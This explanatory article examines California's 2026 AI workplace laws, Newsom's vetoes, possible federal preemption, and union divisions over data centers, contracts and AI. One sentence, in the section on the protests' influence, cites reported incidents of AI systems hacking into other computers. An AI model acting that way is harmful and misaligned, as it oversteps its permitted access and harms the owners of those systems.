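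National Nurses United, which includes the California Nurses Association, said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI, according to Targeted News Service. That is an overstatement, because California already protects hospital staff from retaliation when they complain about unsafe care. But those protections may not cover overriding a program, which is not quite the same as making a complaint, and AB 2575 would have removed that doubt.

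Newsom didn't mention either of the two nurses' bills in his announcement that afternoon. He may have signed AB 1979 and rejected AB 2575 because AB 1979 required much less of technology companies and hospitals, and the hospitals had dropped their opposition to it, but this is only a guess from the contents of the bills. At one stage, AB 2575 would also have stopped companies that make or use medical AI from defending themselves in court by blaming a health worker for failing to override it. This would have made lawsuits against technology companies and hospitals easier to win.

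SB 903 would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI. Therapists at Kaiser had raised fears of being replaced in their contract talks. The bill's veto may have a limited effect inside clinics, because AB 1979 already prevents them from giving AI alone any therapy that the law requires a licensed professional to provide. AB 1979 does less to restrict apps that people use without going through a clinic, and it doesn't stop clinics from using AI for support work that needs no license.

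### From "only some" to "most"

CalMatters published Johnson's article on the afternoon of 30 September, under a headline that read that Newsom had given labor "only some" of what it demanded. By the next morning, the headline had "most" in place of "only some".

Oddly, the news between the two versions was bad for the unions, as Newsom vetoed the two health care bills that the first version had described as undecided. Johnson probably counted the bills differently. The first version listed four new laws, on dismissal, patient care, emotion recognition and bathrooms. It left out SB 951, which Newsom had also announced that day, and AB 1609, which he had signed earlier. Counting seven of the nine bills as signed instead of four would explain the change from "only some" to "most". The photo caption in the updated article still said that Newsom had signed "only some of the bills".

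In the updated article, Johnson also identified Pillion's employer as Kaiser Permanente, which CBS News had not named. She reported that Pillion struggles with the software that scores her empathy because she has a hoarse voice, which explains why Pillion had called it discriminatory. Nurses at Kaiser had also objected to an earlier test of such a tool. Pillion called the new laws "a big win for us and a step in the right direction", but was unhappy about the vetoes.

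### The signing

Newsom signed the bills alongside legislators, union leaders and workers. "AI should expand opportunity — not come at the expense of workers and families," he said, according to ABC News. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the labor laws as one part of a larger package that also included rules on deepfakes, digital watermarks, lawyers who hand their work to AI, and companies that make synthetic genes.

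Newsom spent much of the day attacking President Trump. On 29 September, executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would "self-police". According to Maxwell, Newsom said in a video that what he had heard from Washington was "bullsh*t" and should scare everybody. Trump had also told federal officials to call the technology "super intelligence". Newsom said that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House" and responded with an executive order requiring state agencies to keep calling it artificial intelligence.

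The contrast is fair in that an employer that breaks California's new laws can face penalties, while a company that breaks a promise to the president may face only embarrassment. But the accord and the labor laws address mostly different problems, since the accord covers how companies develop AI safely and the labor laws cover how employers use it. Making the accord binding would not have helped Pillion, and AB 1883 does not address the risks of the most advanced models. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on those models, would have been a stronger comparison for Newsom.

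He also told reporters that the state would "have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", and did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session on AI. A session could have given the unions another chance at the two vetoed bills before he leaves office in January.

The Federation declared victory. Gonzalez said that workers and unions had "changed the national narrative" on how Americans can win against AI taking over their jobs and workplaces. None of the four Federation-sponsored bills she was referring to prevents an employer from replacing a worker with AI. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which supported the bills, told Merchant that they ensured workers could not be "replaced without a safety net". That overstates SB 951, which gives workers an explanation for a layoff.

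The claim to be first is better supported. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO's Massachusetts branch and co-chairs its AI task force with Gonzalez, called California the first state to pass meaningful legislation on AI at work. Gonzalez was more restrained, telling CalMatters that Newsom was "catching up" with public opinion and that unions still had work to do, especially in health care.

The nurses had mixed feelings. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California", but National Nurses United said in a statement the same day that Newsom had failed Californians.

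### How much credit the protests deserve

The San Francisco gathering on 4 September probably changed little by itself. The legislature had already passed the bills, and Newsom had known the unions' demands and threats since February. No report suggests that the gathering, or the parade in Los Angeles three days later, changed his mind. Protests continued after Labor Day. On 15 September, people marched outside the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, partly over AI and jobs.

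The months of lobbying deserve more credit. Most of these bills would not have existed without the unions, which proposed them and found legislators to carry them. Merchant, who has covered the technology industry's efforts to defeat such bills, gives the Federation and its allies most of the credit. He notes that some of the bills are narrow and that legislators scaled back others to pass them.

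That makes it hard to explain why Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act a year after vetoing its predecessor. The unions had put more pressure on him, but the bill had also become much weaker. In Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*, Gonzalez argued that the politics of AI had changed since the veto. Public concern had grown, partly because of recent incidents of AI systems hacking into other computers. Lost Coast Outpost cites a Pew Research poll in which job loss was the main reason Americans gave for worrying about AI. Newsom was also signing many AI laws that unions had not asked for, including more than a dozen to protect children from technology.

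Newsom's presidential ambitions probably helped the unions, but he did not give them everything they wanted. *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026) describes how he vetoed bills on pensions, working from home and the environment that September, angering some unions. Limits on AI may have been an easier way to please labor, because they cost the state budget little and voters in both parties seem to like the general idea.

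If union pressure had been decisive, Newsom would probably have signed all nine bills. My best guess is that the unions' campaign and the public mood made a second veto of the No Robo Bosses Act politically risky, and that the late amendments made the bill easier to sign. The unions made no commitment in return. Steve Smith, an AFL-CIO spokesperson, said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

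### Could Washington override the laws?

Congress can override state laws by passing a law that conflicts with them or expressly replaces them. The president cannot do this by executive order alone. The December 2025 order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the department would have to convince a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids them. That is harder while no federal statute deals specifically with AI in employment. The White House's March recommendation that Congress override state AI laws is therefore the bigger threat, though Congress had not done so by early December.

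In a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, the AFL-CIO and several unions asked Congress for legislation that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could set stricter rules. For example, if a federal law required human review before software could fire someone but not before it could discipline someone, employers in California would still have to follow the state's rules on discipline. A federal ceiling would let them ignore those rules.

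It is unclear whether the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would override state laws. On 30 November, protesters opposed it at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) includes a photo of the protest, but the caption does not describe the Act or the protesters' objections. The article's subject suggests that the Act has some connection to AI, which is not enough to count it as a threat to California's laws.

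A federal override would probably affect some of California's new laws more than others. A ban on state regulation of AI would most clearly threaten AB 1883, which applies only to AI tools, and much of the No Robo Bosses Act. AB 1331 protects workers in bathrooms whether or not the employer uses AI, and SB 951 covers other kinds of automation as well as AI. AB 1979 has some protection because states traditionally decide who may practice medicine or nursing. SB 928 and AB 2148 are probably the safest, since they mostly govern whom California's own universities and schools may employ.

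## Where unions disagree about AI

The union leaders who met in San Francisco did not speak for all of organized labor. Hsu and Martin (2026) reported on Labor Day in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that unions were still working out their positions. Some wanted more protection for workers, while construction unions were already benefiting from the boom in data centers that run AI.

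Unions disagree over whether to pause AI, regulate how employers use it, bargain over it in each workplace or work with the companies that make it. Some combine these approaches. National Nurses United supports a pause on new data centers, while its California affiliate sponsored one of the nine bills and was bargaining with Kaiser.

### Pausing AI

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction until federal safeguards exist, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). Sanders has also called for a much broader pause on AI development itself. People often confuse the two proposals, but under the bill, companies could keep training new models in the data centers they already have.

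Soon after Sanders proposed the bill, he appeared at a press conference on AI with Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, United Auto Workers president Shawn Fain, and American Federation of Teachers (AFT) president Randi Weingarten. Wilkins wrote in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* that they renewed Sanders's call to pause AI development until there are safety nets for displaced workers.

The union leaders' quoted remarks are compatible with letting AI development continue under stricter rules. Shuler said it was "reckless and dangerous" to advance AI at all costs "with no guardrails or protections for people". Fain wanted the working class to get its fair share of the profits, and Weingarten asked Congress to make sure humans stay in charge. Weingarten had appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled his bill, but she later said that the AFT did not support a national moratorium on data centers,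 according to Mills Rodrigo.

Shuler, Weingarten and Sanders shared a platform again in September, at the "Pro-Human Assembly". Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also took part, according to World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile account that presents the event as an alliance with the far right. Appearing with Bannon and Sanders does not show that Shuler supports Bannon's demands or the pause Sanders wants.

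Some unions support the moratorium bill, including, according to Arria, National Nurses United, the Association of Flight Attendants and the American Association of University Professors. The professors' association has been affiliated with the AFT since 2022, so Weingarten disagrees with part of her own organization. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, has argued that labor must unite against data center construction because of the technology data centers make possible. The organizer of the small "Stop AI" rally outside Kaiser demanded a complete halt to AI, but none of these unions is known to have done so.

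The strongest argument against a moratorium is that it would cost construction workers their wages immediately and do little for people whose employers already use AI. The software that rates Nicolle Pillion's empathy runs on computers that already exist. Technology companies could also build in other countries.

Supporters can reply that the pause would last only until Congress passes safeguards, which would give companies that want to build a strong reason to stop blocking them. A moratorium seems more useful as such leverage than as direct protection for jobs, but it only works as leverage if Congress passes it. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that in August, Democrats who might run for president in 2028 were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause.

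Voters are less cautious than unions about opposing data centers. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and notes that ballot initiatives against data centers did well in the November midterms. But people can oppose a data center for its noise or water use without objecting to AI at work.

### Regulating how employers use AI

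The Federation wants the state to set rules for how employers use AI. Lorena Gonzalez prefers laws to state agency rules because agency rules can take years to finalize and enforce. In The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle*, she described much workplace technology as "the old boss with new tools" and gave heat protections for workers, which had taken most of a decade, as an example of slow rulemaking.

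This approach has kept construction unions and office unions on the same side. None of the nine bills concerned data centers, so electricians had no reason to oppose them. But the new laws don't stop employers from automating jobs, which is the harm many workers fear most.

The Teamsters want stricter regulation of driverless vehicles. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that their national president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning for the rule the union backed in Massachusetts requiring a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and driverless truck. Peter Finn told Bomey that the purpose of robotaxis is to "get rid of the driver" at the expense of public safety.

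Safety is the weakest part of the Teamsters' case. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in 2025 that its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the difference is large. If it is roughly right, a rule that slows the spread of robotaxis could lead to more injuries. There is less evidence about driverless trucks, which have covered far fewer miles. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, calls trucking a dangerous job and thinks the Teamsters' campaign is misguided.

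The Teamsters have a better argument about jobs, since a human operator would protect drivers' employment. But the public would have to decide whether those jobs are worth the higher cost of transport and possibly more crashes.

### San José: a guarantee against job cuts

Two unions representing as many as 4,500 San José city workers, AFSCME Local 101 and IFPTE Local 21, tried to get a promise on jobs through their contract. In March 2026, both asked for limits on the city's use of AI as part of wider talks on a contract that expired on 30 June.

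IFPTE Local 21's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change* (2026), the union's opening proposal, would have required the city to notify the union 180 days before looking for an AI vendor and barred it from testing a product until the two sides had finished bargaining. It would also have barred the city from using AI in place of jobs it might create in the future.

Officials replied in April with City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026), which did not mention layoffs. In May, IFPTE Local 21 dropped some of its demands but kept the ban on layoffs, and the City of San José made a second offer. The four texts compare as follows:

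| | Union, 19 March | City, 9 April | Union, 7 May | City, 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | None "solely" because of AI | No rule | None "solely" because of AI | City will "consider" retraining and reassignment first |
| Before the city uses AI | 180 days' notice, then bargaining | No rule | Notice, then bargaining | No rule |
| Future posts | AI may not replace them | No rule | No specific rule | No rule |
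| Regular discussion | Joint committee reviews new systems | One meeting a year | No committee | One meeting a year on AI, two on jobs at risk |
| Hiring, promotion, discipline and evaluation | AI may not be the sole factor | Same | Same | Same |

The two sides agreed on the rule in the last row. It covers hiring and promotion, which the No Robo Bosses Act does not. On discipline, it is weaker than the act, which also sets conditions on decisions that rely primarily on software.

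The city and the unions both say San José has too few staff, but they disagree about whether AI will help. Demetria Machado, chief of staff in the City Manager's Office, told San José Spotlight that AI helps a large city with limited staff maintain its services. IFPTE Local 21's *What We're Fighting For* (2026) warned that AI would become another way to cut staff. It dismissed the city's offer of "semi-regular meetings" as inadequate.

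If a permit office has 20 clerks and the city buys software that can do the work of five, the city's May offer would require it to consider retraining five clerks, but it could then lay them off. The union's version forbids layoffs made "solely" because of AI. That word makes the guarantee much weaker than it sounds, because a city with a budget deficit could say that it also needed to save money. The legislature avoided the same problem in SB 951.

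Neither side's rule on layoffs would apply if five clerks retired and the city did not replace them. The union's May proposal also barred the city from introducing AI "for the purpose of eliminating bargaining unit work", or work done by the union's members. This clause might cover the empty posts, but the union would have to prove that purpose, and the city could say it bought the software to issue permits faster.

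Residents have a reason to be wary of a stronger guarantee. If software makes five clerks unnecessary but the city has to keep them in the same jobs, it has less money for libraries or emergency services. Retraining the clerks for posts the city struggles to fill would avoid much of this cost, and San José is so short of staff that it should have plenty of such posts.

Pay was also a large part of the dispute. The unions wanted raises of 14% over three years, and the city offered 9%. In August, members voted on whether to authorize what would have been the first strike by San José city workers in nearly 20 years, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of San Jose city workers could go on strike* (2026). On 1 September, when local unions launched the People's Tech Coalition outside City Hall, the guarantee against job cuts was still one of the main unresolved issues.

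The two sides reached a tentative agreement in October that averted the strike. KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal* reports that workers will get 3% a year for three years, a one-time 1% bonus, and possibly another 1% in the third year if the city's surplus is large enough. The unions therefore conceded far more on pay than the city did.

KQED reports that the agreement also "lays out safeguards" on AI. That phrase could describe the union's ban on layoffs or little more than the meetings the city had already offered. Officials expected the city council to approve the deal by the end of October. Mayor Matt Mahan said services would improve "as we hire more people and adopt technology", which suggests he does not plan to use AI to shrink the workforce but does not guarantee it.

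### What other contracts promise

Hollywood writers won one of the best-known AI clauses after their 2023 strike. The Writers Guild of America's summary of the contract says that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". A studio therefore cannot treat a chatbot's script as the original work and pay a writer a lower rate to polish it. The clause mainly protects writers' pay and credit on a project, and does not require the studio to make as many shows or hire as many writers as before.

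Casino workers in Las Vegas took a different approach the same year. The Culinary Union's contracts with the big casino companies give workers $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. A bartender with ten years at a hotel would get $20,000. The casino can still automate, but the severance is large enough that it might wait for a bartender to retire before doing so.

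San Francisco's October 2026 deal with its largest city unions prevents layoffs through June 2029 (Baris 2026, *City cuts deal to protect raises, prevent layoffs*). A general ban on layoffs protects workers from AI better than San José's disputed clause would have, because nobody has to prove why the city wanted to cut a job. But the city can still leave vacant jobs unfilled, and the ban expires in less than three years, when AI will probably be much more capable.

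These contracts differ partly because the unions had different leverage. The writers stopped most scripted production for almost five months. San Francisco's teachers also won protections against AI in February 2026, after a strike (Brown, 2026, *SF Educators Win Protections Against AI, but Tech Expansion Continues*). The San José unions settled without striking.

### Why the building trades want data centers

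In a weak construction market, data centers have been very good for electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Mills Rodrigo reports that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction that month. In Northern Virginia, members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) are working many more hours, and the local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

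Most of these jobs end when the building is finished. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, studied them in 2024. It found that a typical data center has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. Once open, it employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. The commission estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, including jobs at suppliers, but most of this employment also comes from construction.

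The job numbers are larger for the data center campus, with several buildings, that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Saline Township, Michigan, under a labor agreement with the building trades. While it was seeking support for the project, the developer, Related Digital, promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs and 450 permanent jobs on site.

A rough calculation shows why unions and local residents see such projects differently. If the Virginia site averages 1,000 construction workers for 18 months, it provides 1,500 worker-years of employment, which the 50 permanent employees would take 30 years to match. Residents who want lasting local jobs see only those 50. Electricians, however, expect every construction job to end and need another project to follow, so the greater risk for their union is that the boom ends. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes about five years, so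 someone who started in 2026 will finish around 2031.

Building trades unions, including the electricians and plumbers, formed an alliance with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centers, according to Bomey. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, also agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenAI on training construction workers.

Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in *The New York Times* that people should support data centers if they want to keep streaming movies, banking online and talking to chatbots. His argument is only partly convincing, because people were streaming and banking online well before the AI boom, so those services cannot explain why the country suddenly needs so many more data centers.

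### The electrician and the clerk

Unions have conflicting interests because the same investment pays for both the construction and the software. A company that spends billions on a data center expects to earn the money back by selling AI services. Some customers will use these services to do more, and others to employ fewer clerks. "One loses, the other might gain," Arthur Wheaton, a labor expert at Cornell University, told Bomey.

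A single construction union can do little about this. If Local 26 refused to build a data center, its members would lose the wages, but an AI company could run the same software from a building in Texas, so clerks' jobs in Virginia would not be noticeably safer. A boycott would need nearly all the trades to join, and even then companies could hire non-union contractors, since only about one in ten US construction workers belongs to a union.

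The trades could instead ask for something in return. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition to AI puts them in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and how companies share profits. AI companies need political allies and would struggle to replace skilled electricians quickly, so they might agree, for example, to pay into a retraining fund for office workers. But the trades would be using their leverage for other unions' members, and their known deals with OpenAI concern construction work and training.

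The AFL-CIO includes unions on both sides of the split, which also limits what it can say. Mills Rodrigo thinks this is why its leaders have been reluctant to join the public opposition to data centers. The split probably also helps explain why Shuler talks about guardrails even when standing next to Sanders.

### Teachers and AI companies

Some unions whose members could lose work to AI also cooperate with the companies that make it. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It planned to train 400,000 teachers over five years. AFT president Randi Weingarten argues that teachers will encounter AI whatever the union does, and should learn to use it on their own terms.

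Arria reports that rank-and-file members have resisted union leaders who embrace AI. The AFT's position can be awkward, as in the San Francisco strike, because the city's teachers' union is an AFT affiliate and Brown writes that the strikers didn't want AI taking jobs.

The obvious objection is that companies are paying to train potential users of their products. The funding is only about $13 for each of the AFT's 1.8 million members, so it seems unlikely to determine the union's policy. A more realistic danger is that teachers will learn how to use these products but little about when not to use them. The AFT could reduce that risk by having independent teachers write the courses and by publishing the terms of the funding.

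### What a contract can do that a law cannot

About 10% of US workers belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share is around 6% in private companies and about a third in government. In California it is roughly 15% overall. Union contracts also cover some non-members, but the great majority of private-sector workers have no union to bargain over AI for them. This is the main weakness of relying on contracts and the best argument for the Federation's bills. The No Robo Bosses Act, for example, protects warehouse workers whether or not they have a union.

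A law also lasts longer than a contract, and a union cannot trade it away for a raise when money is tight. The tentative San José deal runs for three years, after which the unions may have to fight for the same AI clauses again.

But a contract can be much more specific than a law. No legislature could sensibly write one rule for how studios credit scriptwriters, how casinos pay displaced bartenders and which posts a city should offer to permit clerks. Contracts can also guarantee jobs, and they usually give workers a quicker remedy. Under the No Robo Bosses Act, a worker needs the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor to take her case. A union can usually challenge a dismissal through its contract's grievance procedure, and an arbitrator can often order the employer to rehire the worker.

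Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told The Markup that unions in California could use public policy and bargaining to advance each other. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have helped bargaining by giving public-sector unions 45 days' notice, so that unions like those in San José had time to negotiate before a city bought AI.

Public employees can also seek AI protections through local governments. In March, Santa Clara County's supervisors committed to writing AI policy with employees and pledged that technology would "augment workers, not replace them", according to Working Partnerships USA. AFSCME reports that Austin's city council passed a resolution with AI protections for city workers after a campaign by their union. Texas law bars most public employees from collective bargaining, so the union could not have won a contract clause. A resolution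 is easier to get than a contract, but a later council can repeal it without the union's consent.
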